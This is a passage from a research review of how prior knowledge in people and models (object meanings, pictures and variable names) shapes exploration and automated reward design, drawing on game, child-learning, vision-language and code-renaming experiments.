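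They ranked knowledge of how to operate things last. In another version, the ladders looked normal, but to climb them players had to press up and then alternate between left and right. Players finished in 3.6 minutes with 6 deaths. This is a small example of a world with changed rules, and it did less harm than masking the meanings. However, the change affected only one kind of object, and players could still see that the ladders led somewhere useful.

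A general expectation matters so much because it lets players apply what they learn about one object to others. Expecting similar things to behave alike helps with every platform, ladder and enemy once the player has met one of each, whereas knowing that spikes are dangerous helps only with spikes. In the masked-meaning version, a player who finds that one coloured block does something has reason to visit the other coloured blocks. In the hidden-object version, most of the blocks are decoys, so the same discovery gives little guidance.

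The players' progress fits this explanation. The door is at the top of the level, so Dubey and colleagues measured how long people took to reach each height. With affordances masked, players were slow at first and sped up once they learned which texture they could stand on and which they could climb. Without visual similarity, players had to learn this again for each platform and stayed slow all the way up.

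The ranking is less clear-cut than the raw times suggest, because the versions overlap. The hidden-object version also masked meanings, since its real objects looked just as they did in the masked-meaning version. The version without visual similarity also masked affordances. Subtracting the time for the simpler version in each pair gives a fairer comparison:

| Expectation removed | Calculation | Minutes added |
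|---|---|---|
| Distinct things are worth investigating | 7.7 − 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Things that look alike behave alike | 7.6 − 4.7 | 2.9 |
| Surfaces show what they allow | 4.7 − 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Objects have familiar meanings | 4.3 − 1.8 | 2.5 |

The order hardly changes, but the gaps become much smaller. By this measure, losing visual similarity adds no more time than losing affordances. The subtraction is valid only if the separate effects add up to the combined effect, but the four figures total 11.7 minutes, whereas masking everything at once added about 18. People probably make up for one missing expectation by relying more on the others, so each one looks less important when it alone is missing.

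Dubey and colleagues note that the ranking roughly follows the order in which infants acquire these expectations. Babies expect objects to move as connected wholes by about 2 months and start grouping things by similarity at 3 to 5 months. They learn to tell a walkable step from a cliff at about 18 months, and to recognise individual objects quickly at 18 to 24 months. The match is suggestive, but with so few items ranked, it could easily be a coincidence.

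### Was it really the missing knowledge?

Covering a screen with coloured blocks removes information, but it also makes the screen busier, which could slow people down on its own. Dubey and colleagues tested this by training a learning agent on altered pictures. What the pictures mean should not affect an agent with no expectations, so if it also slowed down, the clutter might be the cause.

The main game was too hard for the agent, so the researchers altered the small princess game instead. Even in that game, a standard learning algorithm and an exhaustive search did not come close to finishing in 10 million steps. The researchers therefore used a curiosity-driven agent, which earns extra reward for reaching situations it could not predict. For each version, they reported the average of five successful runs.

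Masking meanings, objects or affordances made no significant difference to this agent. This supports the view that people slowed down because they had lost useful knowledge, but only weakly, because five runs per version could easily miss a moderate slowdown and averaging only successful runs would hide an increase in failures. The agent was also not tested on the version with reversed meanings, but visual clutter is less of a worry there because coins and ice creams are ordinary game pictures.

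Removing visual similarity did slow the agent, which needed nearly twice as many steps. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional neural network, which applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in an image and so treats similar-looking things alike. That explanation is plausible, but it means the agent also had a built-in prior about visual similarity. We therefore can't use the agent as a control to tell how much of the human slowdown in that version came from lost knowledge and how much from a harder picture.

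The true average time for the fully masked game is probably above 20 minutes, because quitting and the 30-minute limit both tend to remove the slowest players. So many people quit that Dubey and colleagues raised the pay to $2.25, and many of those who finished said they could do so only by memorising the level.

All these measurements come from one platform game, in which a player must recognise dangers at a glance. Meanings may matter more or less in a slow puzzle like DoorKey. Pouncy and Gershman (2022), in *Inductive biases in theory-based reinforcement learning*, defend video games as a practical stand-in for the complexity of the real world, but capturing that complexity would require many games. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) used 27 basic games and several variants of each, all with plain coloured blocks for objects.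 Every player saw the blocks, so there is no unmasked group for calculating how much the masking hurt performance. The crafting game is at least a second genre in which masked meanings hurt, but the evidence on reversed meanings comes only from the platform game.

### When the obvious goal ends the search

In the original platform game, people's prior knowledge helped them. Dubey and colleagues also built a very simple game in which it reduced their reward. The screen shows a robot and a princess, and the empty space around them contains invisible rewards. The thirty people who played it assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. Over 30 runs, an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward on average.

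Whether the people played badly depends on their goal. Nothing on the screen indicated that there were other rewards, and players who only wanted to finish the game did so efficiently. The random agent learned nothing and did well only because it kept finding rewards by chance before it touched the princess. It would do very badly at a task that required fetching a key and carrying it to a door.

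The game shows how acting on a confident guess can keep people from finding evidence against it. Touching the princess ended the episode, so anyone who guessed that she was the goal had no chance to discover what else was worth collecting. A reward designer that made the same guess would train an agent to go to the princess too, and the agent would get a perfect score if the success test also checked only for her.

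Teaching can narrow a search in a similar way. In *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 preschool children a toy made of coloured pipes with four hidden functions: one tube squeaked, one lit up, a pad played music and two other tubes contained a mirror. In one group, an experimenter said she would show the child how the toy worked and made it squeak. In the second, she did the same but then broke off immediately, saying she had forgotten to write something down. In the third, she seemed to discover the squeak by accident, and in the fourth she demonstrated nothing. Each child then played alone for as long as they liked.

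| What the child saw first | Playing time (seconds) | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full lesson | 119 | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| An interrupted lesson | 180 | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| An apparent accident | 133 | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 | 6.15 | 1.15 |

The statistical tests compared the full lesson with the other three groups combined. Playing time is the least convincing measure, because the children who saw the accident stopped playing almost as soon as those who had the lesson. The difference in actions is more persuasive, because it was already present in the first minute of play.

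Bonawitz and colleagues argue that the children were reasoning well. A helpful teacher who knows the toy would normally show everything it does, because she chooses demonstrations that lead the learner to the truth. Suppose a child initially thinks the toy is equally likely to only squeak or to squeak and light up, and that a teacher whose toy did both would show only the squeak 5% of the time. If the teacher shows only the squeak, the odds that the toy does nothing else become 1 to 0.05, or 20 to 1. An accidental squeak is about equally likely with either toy, so it leaves the odds at about 1 to 1.

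A second experiment, with 64 children, tested this account. Children who overheard a lesson given to another child found an average of 0.75 other functions, close to the 0.50 for children taught directly. Those who overheard the same lesson given to an adult found 1.31. This fits the idea that children consider whether a lesson was meant for someone who knows about as much as they do. Bonawitz and colleagues concede that the children may have paid less attention when the learner was their own parent, though they learned about the squeak equally well.

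*Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, a later experiment with a similar toy, found that instruction reduced the children's range of actions and discoveries only when it came with a demonstration. This is consistent with the explanation above, since a teacher's choice of what to show suggests that there is nothing else to find.

A reward designer could draw the same inference from its prompt. If the task description mentions only a key, the designer could reasonably assume that the writer mentioned everything that matters. That assumption works when the writer understood the whole task, but in an unfamiliar environment the writer may have found only one of its four functions. None of these experiments tested whether language models reason about prompts this way.

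### Unusual rules

People also have expectations about how causes work, and these can survive a lot of contrary evidence. Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues (2014), in *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, showed people a machine that lit up and played music when certain objects, called blickets, were on it. Some people saw demonstrations in which one blicket was enough, while others saw that the machine needed two at once, which is less common in everyday life.

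Everyone then watched the machine with three new objects, D, E and F. In the second of the three experiments, neither D nor E turned the machine on alone, but D and F together did, and so did all three. If one blicket is enough, only F has to be a blicket, but if it takes two, D must be one as well. After seeing the two-blicket demonstrations, 92% of the 4- and 5-year-olds said D was a blicket, compared with 25% of the adults. When asked how to turn the machine on, 21 of 25 children chose several objects, while 18 of 28 adults chose one.

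The children had individual sessions, whereas the adults were undergraduates who wrote down their answers in groups. But inattention is unlikely to explain the difference in results, because the adults did at least as well as the children when one blicket was enough. The choice of objects also rules out the explanation that children and adults merely used the word "blicket" differently. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* reports the same pattern among low-income children and adults in Peru and among children in Head Start, a US preschool programme for poor families.

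Lucas and colleagues explain the result with Bayes' rule. Both groups started out favouring the one-blicket rule, but adults favoured it much more strongly. They fitted a model in which one parameter represents how many blickets the machine needs. The best-fitting prior on this parameter had a variance of 0.05 for adults and 1.9 for children. An alternative is that children begin with similar beliefs but are more willing to try unlikely ones. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations.

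The objects were plain blocks whose looks revealed nothing, so this isn't strictly a semantic prior. It persisted when Lucas and colleagues replaced the machine with flowers that made a toy bear sneeze, and none of the 27 adults identified the flower corresponding to D. Masking the names in an environment may therefore leave a designer with strong, mistaken beliefs about how its parts work together.

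The adults in these experiments only watched. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) let adults run their own tests on a similar machine with four objects. It assigned 102 people to test whatever they liked and another 102 to each watch the tests of one person in the first group. A third group of 102 proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's. Half of each group faced a machine that worked only when all of its causal objects were used together.

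On that machine, 69% of the people who ran their own tests picked out exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched the same tests with the same results. People who proposed tests but saw someone else's results did worst, at 12%. They had to reconcile their own plans with results that didn't match, which may have been more confusing than having no plan.

The unusual rule was still harder to learn than the common one when people could run tests. They ran 9.6 tests on average when the machine needed several objects and 6.4 when one was enough. Both the rule and the objects were correctly identified by 34 of 51 testers in the first case and 48 of 51 in the second. The study shows that adults can learn the unusual rule fairly well, but it included no children, so it doesn't show that adults learn it as well as children do.

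Samiei and colleagues gave the same task to six language models, which also chose their own tests. GPT-5 solved 22 of the 24 machines that needed two objects together and all 24 that needed only one, a higher success rate than the average adult's. DeepSeek's reasoning model also solved all 24 of the easier machines but only 8 of the harder ones, while its ordinary chat model solved 11 of the easier machines and 1 of the harder ones. These models are old now, and even then GPT-5 did not share the difficulty. The results concern learning how a machine works, not designing a reward, but a designer with too strong a belief in simple causes might reward an agent just for using a key, even though the key works only in combination with something else.

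### From players to reward designers

A player both has the expectations and does the learning, but in reward design the expectations come from the model and the agent does the learning. Experimenters can therefore run a cleaner test by changing only the pictures or names given to the model and leaving the agent's input alone, so that any difference in the agent's success must come through the reward. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) alters the pictures given to a vision-language model in this way, but uses the model's scores for something other than reward.

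The ranking of human expectations only partly applies to models. A model that writes code receives a list of variables in which someone has already divided the environment into objects. From names such as `object_1` and `object_2`, it can't tell what the objects mean, but it can tell that there are two, and shared types or classes may show which ones are alike. Masking the names in code is therefore closer to the version of the game that took people 4.3 minutes than to the one that took 20. A model that works from raw images has to find the objects itself, so hiding them could hinder it as much as it hindered people.

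People and automated reward designers differ most in how often they can revise their assumptions. In the reversed platform game, people died on average 13.7 times in 6.1 minutes, or about once every 27 seconds, and each death gave them a chance to revise a belief. *Eureka*'s designer had only five rounds, and a designer that writes a single reward before any interaction has no chance to revise.

Players took 1.8 minutes longer with reversed meanings than with masked ones, but that difference is a poor guide to how much reversal would harm an automated reward designer. It measures only delay, because everyone who finished the game had found the goal. A designer that commits to a wrong guess never finds out that it was wrong. Players' first choices are a better guide. Without meanings, only about a third of players reached the key first, while in the princess game all the players went straight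 for the princess.

One obvious remedy is to let the designer explore the environment before it writes a reward. Samiei and colleagues found that people who watched tests learned less than the people who chose them, even though both saw identical evidence. If models resemble people, a recording of someone else's play would help the designer less than choosing what to try. Samiei and colleagues conclude that language models do not consistently gain from choosing their own tests. However, the models chose their own tests in all 288 trials, so the study could not compare them with models that only watched.

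## Changing the pictures that a vision-language model judges

The replay experiment mentioned above is the closest counterpart for models to the game that Dubey and colleagues gave people. Its designers built VLM-RB, a system in which a small vision-language model watches clips of an agent's past attempts and picks out the ones worth studying again. They then altered only the pictures in those clips. The model supplies no reward, so the results concern a task related to reward design. But like a reward designer, the model has to decide whether a clip shows success.

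### How a model picks what the agent studies

Many reinforcement learning algorithms store the agent's past steps in a replay buffer. Each entry records a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. During training, the algorithm repeatedly draws small batches of entries and adjusts the agent's estimates to fit them. The simplest scheme draws every entry with equal probability. In a sparse-reward puzzle like DoorKey, this wastes a lot of training because nearly all the early entries show aimless wandering.

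Prioritised replay draws some entries more often than others, usually those with a large temporal-difference error δ. This error is the gap between the future reward the agent predicted for a step and the better estimate it can make after seeing what followed. A large gap suggests that the agent can learn something from the step. Early in DoorKey, though, the gaps mean little because an agent that has never earned a reward is only comparing its own guesses.

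VLM-RB adds a judgement from outside. The model, Meta's Perception-LM with one billion parameters, receives 32 frames and a question asking whether they contain "a clear instance of goal satisfaction". If it puts the probability of "yes" above 0.5, each step in the clip gets the label *v* = 1, and otherwise *v* = 0. The priority of step *i* is *p*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ × |δᵢ|, and the chance of drawing it is

λ × (*p*ᵢ + ε)^α ÷ Σⱼ(*p*ⱼ + ε)^α + (1 − λ) ÷ *N*.

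Here *N* is the number of stored steps, α sets how strongly priorities affect sampling, and ε is a tiny number that keeps any priority from being zero. The weight λ starts at 0, which makes replay purely uniform, and rises to 0.5 over the first half of training.

The question doesn't mention the goal or any object, so the model has to infer success from the images. On a test set of clips, it answered "yes" to 99% of those in which the agent reached the goal, but only 69% of its "yes" answers were correct. Of the 185 clips it wrongly labeled "yes", 137 showed the agent picking up the key or opening the door. These mistakes are useful in replay because the agent needs to learn those steps anyway. If the same labels were used directly as a reward, the agent would be rewarded for picking up the key even if it went no further.

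The method works well when the pictures are accurate. In a 16×16 DoorKey room, averaged over two learning algorithms, success peaked at 92%, compared with 48% for ordinary prioritised replay and 24% for uniform replay.

### Swapped sprites and abstract textures

For the picture test, the designers changed only the frames they sent to the scoring model. The rules stayed the same, and so did the agent's input, which is a grid of numbers and contains no pictures.

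| Pictures shown to the scorer | What changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | Near-perfect success and the fastest learning |
| Misleading | Objects took on conflicting pictures, such as a key drawn as lava or a door drawn as a box | Slower learning and lower final success |
| Abstract | High-contrast patterns replaced the objects | Success no better than with ordinary prioritised replay, and the widest spread between runs |

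The agent never saw the altered pictures, so the drop must have come through the labels. How much success the agent lost depends on how well ordinary prioritised replay does, which varies with the learning algorithm. In the 16×16 room, the success rate with ordinary prioritised replay peaked at 80% with DQN, the algorithm used in most of the follow-up tests, but at only 16% with the related algorithm IQN. With DQN, then, pictures without meaning probably lowered the agent's success rate by about 20 percentage points.

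The abstract pictures apparently did more damage than the misleading ones, whereas the misleading ones did more damage to people and to the ideal reasoner in the five-object room. However, the human and model tests may not be comparable. A high-contrast pattern can hide the boundaries between objects as well as their identities, and people also did far worse in the fully masked game than in the reversed one. A swapped sprite still clearly shows a single object, so if a "lava" tile disappears when the agent reaches it, a model judging progress could still detect the change.

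The swaps were also fairly mild, and nothing in the room was a strong decoy. A box is not a threat, and DoorKey has no traps, so the designers' example of a misleading picture, a trap that looks like a goal, can't occur there. Each condition had five training runs with widely varying results, so the order of the conditions could easily change in a repeat.

The formula suggests another reason why the abstract pictures brought success down to that particular level. If the model answers "yes" to everything, every *v* is 1 and the priorities are just those of ordinary prioritised replay. If it always answers "no", every priority is zero and the draws become uniform. Neither is far-fetched. Even with normal pictures, a shorter wording of the question made the model label every clip "yes", and a vague one about whether "anything important" happens made it label every clip "no". A model baffled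 by strange textures might have done something similar. (An earlier version of VLM-RB left δ out of the priority in DoorKey, and there a constant answer of either kind would have meant uniform replay.)

### What kept the damage small

VLM-RB is designed to limit the effect of wrong labels. Since λ never exceeds 0.5, at least half of each batch comes from uniform draws on average, so every stored step keeps at least half the chance of being drawn that it would have under uniform replay, however wrong the model's label is. In practice, the labels changed how often steps were drawn by much less than that. Steps labelled "yes" came up 1.41 times as often as under uniform replay, and steps labelled "no" came up 0.91 times as often.

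The true sparse reward also stays in place. A wrong label changes which past experiences the agent replays but not the rewards recorded in them, so circling near a decoy still earns no reward. For an agent that keeps its value estimates in a table, in a deterministic environment like DoorKey, the final estimates don't depend on how often it replays each step, as long as it keeps replaying all of them. Neural networks have no such guarantee, but they still train towards the correct reward.

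Uniform draws mattered even with accurate pictures. The agent never solved the 16×16 room when the designers removed these draws altogether, but its success rate peaked at 100% when they raised λ gradually to 1. The agent seems to need broad experience mainly at the start, which is also when a model's judgments of an unfamiliar room are least tested.

Another experiment shows how many wrong labels the system can absorb. The designers took "yes" labels away from a random share of the clips that had them and gave them to clips that didn't. This version used the labels alone, without δ:

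| Share of "yes" labels moved | Success after a million steps |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 96% |
| 25% | 100% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 75% | 44% |

Uniform replay reached 20% in the same room, so even the worst labels were apparently better than none, although the last two figures have standard errors of 20 points or more. Misleading pictures may do more harm than random label errors. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, most key pick-ups are still labelled correctly. But if a key looks like lava, the model may mislabel every pick-up, and the labels would then give the agent no help with that step.

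It is also unclear whether a better model would identify the objects correctly despite the changed pictures. Versions of Perception-LM with three and eight billion parameters gave no consistent improvement, but that comparison used the normal pictures, on which the small model already did well. A much stronger model might infer from the agent's movements that the "lava" is a key, or it might equally have a stronger prior about what lava is and be misled more.

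### When the picture sets the reward

Other systems compute the reward directly from the picture, with no uniform half to dilute a mistake. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents the most direct method. It uses CLIP, a model that turns images and sentences into vectors, so that an image and a fitting description point in similar directions. A person writes a short description of the desired state, and the reward at each step is the cosine similarity between the vectors for that description and for a picture of the current state. The person can also describe a neutral state. The software then gives more weight to the difference between neutral and desired, which should make the reward depend less on irrelevant parts of the scene.

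CLIP made a better reward model when the researchers rendered the environment with more realistic textures. This is evidence about reward design itself, because the quality of the reward changed with the rendering while the task and the description of success stayed the same. However, the result concerns realism, not meaning. Plain textures make a picture harder to recognise, whereas drawing a key as lava makes it easy to recognise as the wrong thing.

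Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, rewarded an agent for reaching situations that look interesting. Their method extends the one in *Motif* from text messages to images, and runs as follows:

1. An agent explores without any task, earning reward for reaching states where its predictions are uncertain. This yields a stock of pictures.
2. GPT-4 picks the more interesting picture of each pair, or neither, and a small network turns its choices into a score, *r*_sem.
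3. A new agent explores with this score as part of its reward, and learns a world model, an internal simulator that predicts what its actions will lead to.

The exploring agent's reward is *r*_sem + β × *r*_dis. The second term measures how much several learned predictors disagree about what comes next, so it is high where the agent still has something to learn. The weight β is small while *r*_sem is below a threshold and larger above it. This is meant to make the agent go to an interesting place first and then experiment there.

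In two small dungeon tasks built on NetHack, the score rose just before the agent picked up a key, and again when the agent stood at a locked door or chest with the key in hand. Agents exploring with SENSEI found keys, doors and chests more often than agents driven by uncertainty alone. They also completed both tasks more often, without being rewarded for it. In a simulation of a robot arm at a desk, SENSEI agents handled most of the objects more often.

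The disagreement term was essential. When Sancaktar and colleagues removed it, the agent in one task fetched the key, went to the chest and hovered there. Standing at the chest with the key earned reward because it looked interesting, and opening the chest would have ended the episode and stopped the reward. This is the same kind of loop as the one around the decoy in the earlier arithmetic, but here the chest was the correct object and GPT-4 judged it sensibly. A reward for how a situation looks is prone to this problem even when appearances are accurate.

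Misleading pictures would presumably make the problem worse. In the desk simulation, GPT-4 judged the pairs using a description of the scene as context, and the results were roughly the same whether GPT-4 wrote the description from an image or a person wrote it. Letting GPT-4 write it is convenient when objects look like what they are, but in a reversed room the model would misidentify the key in its description and carry the error into every comparison. The agent would then spend its "go" phase heading for whatever looked like treasure. Uncertainty might still drive it to try the real key eventually, since *r*_dis does not depend on how GPT-4 interprets the objects.

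The mistake would also matter less if the agent later trained on a true task reward. Sancaktar and colleagues did this in the dungeon tasks, where agents that started from SENSEI's world model learned faster than agents that started from scratch. If the mistake misdirected exploration, the world model would be trained on little data about keys, which would slow later learning but not change the goal. This is a prediction, because their experiments used the usual pictures. They do report that the scores get worse when one object hides another, a problem they reduced by adding a second camera. They also expect photorealistic images to help, because vision-language models are trained on so many photographs.

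### Seeing the board and still naming the wrong winner

A model that gives a disguised room the wrong score may have misread the picture, or it may have read the picture correctly and drawn the wrong conclusion. *Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) separates the two by keeping the pictures the same and changing the rule. The pictures show finished games of noughts and crosses, Connect Four, Reversi, and Dots and Boxes, with 300 boards per game and no draws. The prompt states either the standard rule, such as that the player with more pieces wins, or its inverse, that the player with fewer pieces wins. The model then has to name the winner or the loser.

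Across 14 models, accuracy averaged 67.1% under the standard rules and 52.5% under the inverse ones. Guessing would give 50%. The models did worse under the inverse rules in all four games, and 13 of the 14 did worse overall. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 66.8% under the standard rules and 71.7% under the inverse ones.

A model that ignores the stated rule gives the same answer to both versions of a question. Exactly one of those answers is right, so its accuracies on the two versions must add up to 100%. Molmo2-4B, a small open model, scored 63.3% and 34.1%, a total of 97.4%, so it answered almost as if it had not been told the rule. GPT-5.2 scored 88.0% and 76.4%, so it clearly used the rule most of the time. Its gap of 11.6 points was also smaller than the 19-point gap of the older GPT-4.1.

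Alam then varied the pictures and the wording to find the cause:

| How the model received the question | Standard rule | Inverse rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture and wording | 67.1% | 52.5% | 14.6 |
| Random letters in place of the usual pieces | 67.8% | 54.9% | 12.9 |
| Chequered board | 65.9% | 52.9% | 13.0 |
| "Winner" and "loser" replaced by KAP and POM | 65.4% | 63.1% | 2.3 |
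| KAP and POM, defined as good and bad outcomes | 66.2% | 53.5% | 12.7 |
| Question about the pieces, with no winner or loser | 71.0% | 68.8% | 2.2 |
| Board typed out as text, with no picture | 69.2% | 58.6% | 10.6 |

Changing the look of the board made little difference. Replacing two words with nonsense nearly closed the gap, and adding one sentence saying that KAP is the favourable outcome reopened it. The models could tell who had fewer pieces about as well as who had more, but they struggled to treat fewer pieces as a good result. Most of the gap remained when the board was typed out, so it comes largely from how the models handle the words.

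Reasoning step by step raised accuracy substantially, to 85.0% and 74.1%, but left a gap of 10.9 points. Combining reasoning with the nonsense tags gave 84.8% and 84.1%. When Alam trained models further on only one rule, they improved on that rule but fell below their starting level on the opposite one. Training on both rules in two of the games also improved results in the other two games.

No agent learns anything in these games, and the model writes no reward. But the prompt told the models what counted as success, and many still answered according to the usual meaning of winning, so better goal inference would not prevent this failure. A vision-language model that scores an agent's progress could make the same error even when its instructions are clear. The table suggests a simple precaution, which is to ask the model about the state of the board and let ordinary code decide whether that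 state deserves a reward.

Alam also tried disguises on an existing set of doctored images, in which animals may have an extra leg and logos or flags contain the wrong number of elements. The 14 models counted the legs correctly 3.6% of the time, and 93.2% of their answers gave the animal's usual number. Turning the pictures upside down raised accuracy to 5.7%, and also asking for a count of "ITEMs" raised it to 22.2%. Over the whole set, the combined disguise raised accuracy from 11.6% to 20.7%, and every model improved.

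Making things less familiar improved the judgement here but ruined it in DoorKey, where the familiar reading was right. Recognising a key that looks like a key is useful, but a three-legged bird's legs are easier to count if the model doesn't think of it as a bird. Someone who suspects that a room's pictures are misleading might therefore do better to mask them before showing them to a reward designer, although 22.2% is still a poor score for counting legs.

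## Changing the names that a language model reads

A model that writes reward code can infer from names like `key`, `door` and `lava` what to collect, open and avoid before the agent has taken a step, much as a person can from sprites. Some reward-writing prompts rely heavily on names. *Text2Touch* (2025) uses language models to write rewards for a robot hand that works by touch. It started from Eureka's prompt, but the resulting code often had syntax errors or mismatched variable types, so the project listed the name and type of every available variable. The model can use the types to write valid code, but only the names suggest which variables are worth rewarding.

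The names in a program don't affect what it does, so an experimenter can remove or swap them.

### One reward under three sets of names

A room contains a key, a locked door, a patch of lava and a goal square. The function `used(x)` is true on the single step when the agent first takes, opens or enters the object `x`. A sensible reward for this room takes five lines:

| Line | True names | Neutral names | Swapped names |
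|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `r = 0` | `r = 0` | `r = 0` |
| 2 | `if used(key): r += 0.2` | `if used(w): r += 0.2` | `if used(door): r += 0.2` |
| 3 | `if used(door): r += 0.3` | `if used(c): r += 0.3` | `if used(key): r += 0.3` |
| 4 | `if used(lava): r -= 1` | `if used(p): r -= 1` | `if used(goal): r -= 1` |
| 5 | `if used(goal): r += 1` | `if used(h): r += 1` | `if used(lava): r += 1` |

If the room's own code uses the same names, all three programs give the agent identical rewards. Suppose a designer knows the four numbers and has to match them to lines 2 to 5. This is easy with the true names, but with the neutral names the designer has a one in four chance of putting the +1 in the right place.

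With the swapped names, a designer that reads only the names gets all four lines wrong, but the mistakes in lines 4 and 5 are more serious. The bonuses of 0.2 and 0.3 in lines 2 and 3 are swapped, so an agent that fetches the real key and opens the real door still collects 0.5 in total. The signs in lines 4 and 5 are swapped, so the agent earns 1 for walking into the real lava and loses 1 for reaching the real goal.

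The transition code, which computes what each action does and when the episode ends, would help with some of this. It shows that the agent can carry one of the objects, that a second opens only if the agent is carrying the first, and that entering either of the other two ends the episode. A designer that follows this code gets lines 2 and 3 right whatever the names are, though models may not follow rules stated as code. The code doesn't specify which ending is the success, so a designer that ignores the names has an even chance of getting lines 4 and 5 right, and one that relies on the names gets both wrong. Observing one reward would be enough to tell which ending is the success.

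Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*. They showed a language model sequences of actions and observations from several small environments, with objects represented by numbers and no task description, reward or signal that an episode had ended. In a room with a key and a locked door, the model in most runs identified both objects and the action that opens the door. The key's number was 7 rather than MiniGrid's standard 5, so the model probably didn't just recall the code. In a room with lava, it described the lava as something unclear and never identified it as a hazard. The model could use behaviour alone to recover what lines 2 and 3 require, but not what line 4 requires.

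### Pinductor and its name ablation

The main subject of that study is Pinductor, a system in which a language model writes an executable model of an environment. The program has four functions, which say how episodes start, what each action changes, what the agent sees, and what reward it earns. In MiniGrid, the language model receives a task description, ten recorded episodes that include failures, and a code template that lists object types by name and number, such as `lava = 11`. The system then works as follows:

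1. The language model writes the four functions.
2. The software starts from several guesses about the hidden state, runs the recorded actions through the program, and compares the predicted observations with the real ones.
3. The language model receives a score and a list of the worst mismatches, including wrongly predicted rewards, and revises the code.
4. A planner uses one of the best programs to choose actions in the real environment. After each live episode, the language model can revise the code again.

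This is close to reward design, since a language model writes a reward function and a planner acts to maximise it. But Pinductor's reward function should reproduce a reward the environment already gives, and the recorded episodes include that reward. A designer guessing at an unstated goal has no such evidence. The evidence is of limited use in MiniGrid, where the score in step 2 covers only observations. A wrong reward function doesn't lower that score, so the list of mismatches is the language model's only feedback about the error.

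Six and colleagues replaced the meaningful names of the environment and its objects with less informative labels in five MiniGrid tasks: an empty room, a room with the goal in a random corner, a room with lava, a locked door with a key, and four connected rooms. Pinductor's average reward fell across the environments. Each condition had ten runs and the error margins were wide, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the size of the drop in any one task.

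A related test removed the written description but apparently kept the template with its list of object names. The average rewards were:

| Task | Full description | No description |
|---|---|---|
| Goal in a random corner | 0.582 | 0.384 |
| Four rooms | 0.433 | 0.130 |
| Lava | 0.594 | 0.000 |
| Key and locked door | 0.357 | 0.243 |

The second column averages only nine episodes per task, against 30 in the first. Still, the total failure on the lava task suggests that seeing the word `lava` in a list isn't enough for the model to build a usable program. Reward on the key-and-door task fell by only about a third, which fits the finding that the model can work out keys and doors from behaviour.

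Six and colleagues also replaced the names with abstract labels for POMDP Coder, an earlier system introduced in *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (Curtis, Tang and colleagues, 2025). A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the situation. Like Pinductor, POMDP Coder has a language model write the environment as code, but it learns from records of the true state, including what the agent couldn't see at the time. Its performance dropped less than Pinductor's when the names were replaced, and on some tasks it did better with the abstract labels than with the original names.

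Six and colleagues offer two explanations. Records of the true state are evidence that doesn't depend on names, so they remain useful after renaming. Suggestive names can also mislead, and removing them helps when they do. Six and colleagues add that some of the pattern may be noise.

One of their published examples shows how a suggestive phrase can mislead. In the lava task, the agent can walk into lava, which ends the episode with no reward. But the task description mentions a "wall of lava", and the first programs from both systems treated lava as a barrier that blocks movement. The output of POMDP Coder's language model gave the phrase as the reason. After the model received state records in which the agent stood on lava squares, it corrected the code.

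Pinductor had no such records, and in five of ten runs its final program still made lava impassable. Those runs earned an average reward of 0.457, compared with 0.514 for the runs with exactly correct programs. The difference was small because the planner avoids lava whether the program treats it as a wall or as deadly. On a block-stacking task, however, a wrong guess about what happens at the end of the row, which the demonstrations never showed, led the planner to choose a move that didn't work. This mistake affected 11 of the 30 evaluation episodes, and all 11 earned no reward.

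The models may also have recognized the environment despite the renaming. In the name ablation, the outputs of 48 of 50 Pinductor runs and 35 of 50 POMDP Coder runs still mentioned MiniGrid. Names are only one source of information, as Wang and colleagues found when they removed event messages from a reward-writing prompt. A small grid with actions such as "toggle" could be enough to identify MiniGrid. If so, the models may still have been recalling how MiniGrid works, and the ablation understates how much they depend on prior knowledge.

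Six and colleagues caution that a mention doesn't prove the language model relied on what it mentioned. The model could also have copied the word from a class name such as `MinigridState`, if the renaming left those names in place. In a separate block-stacking test, giving the classes generic names did no detectable harm, but the blocks in that task are numbered, so the original names in the code carried little meaning. The first program was exactly right in 55% of 20 attempts with generic names and 36% of 50 attempts with the original ones. Replacing the task description with a neutral sentence lowered the rate to 10% of 10 attempts.

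### Missing names and false names

Pinductor's ablation removed names but didn't substitute wrong ones. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested both changes on ordinary Python programs. Their tasks were summarising code and predicting its output, so the results are only indirectly relevant to reward design. Summarising is the more relevant task because it requires working out what a program is for.

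The summaries got much worse when the code's purpose was conveyed mainly by its names. GPT-4o recognised a class as the game Minesweeper when it saw the original names. After renaming, it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game. GPT-4o's average score for summarising whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and three other models lost between 11 and 20 points. On solutions to programming contests, where the typical variable name is already only about two characters long, no model lost six points or more. GPT-4o graded all the summaries, including its own.

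Those scores pool different kinds of renaming, but the output-prediction test reports them separately. The table gives the percentage of outputs predicted correctly at the first attempt, averaged here over the four models:

| Names in the code | Example | Ordinary classes | Contest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Numbered placeholders | `class1`, `var2` | 81.4 | 83.5 |
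| Look-alike strings | Long runs of near-identical characters | 75.8 | 76.3 |
| Terms from another field | `adrenaline_fd` | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| Names that imply the wrong behaviour | A summing function called `compute_max` | 81.1 | 87.2 |

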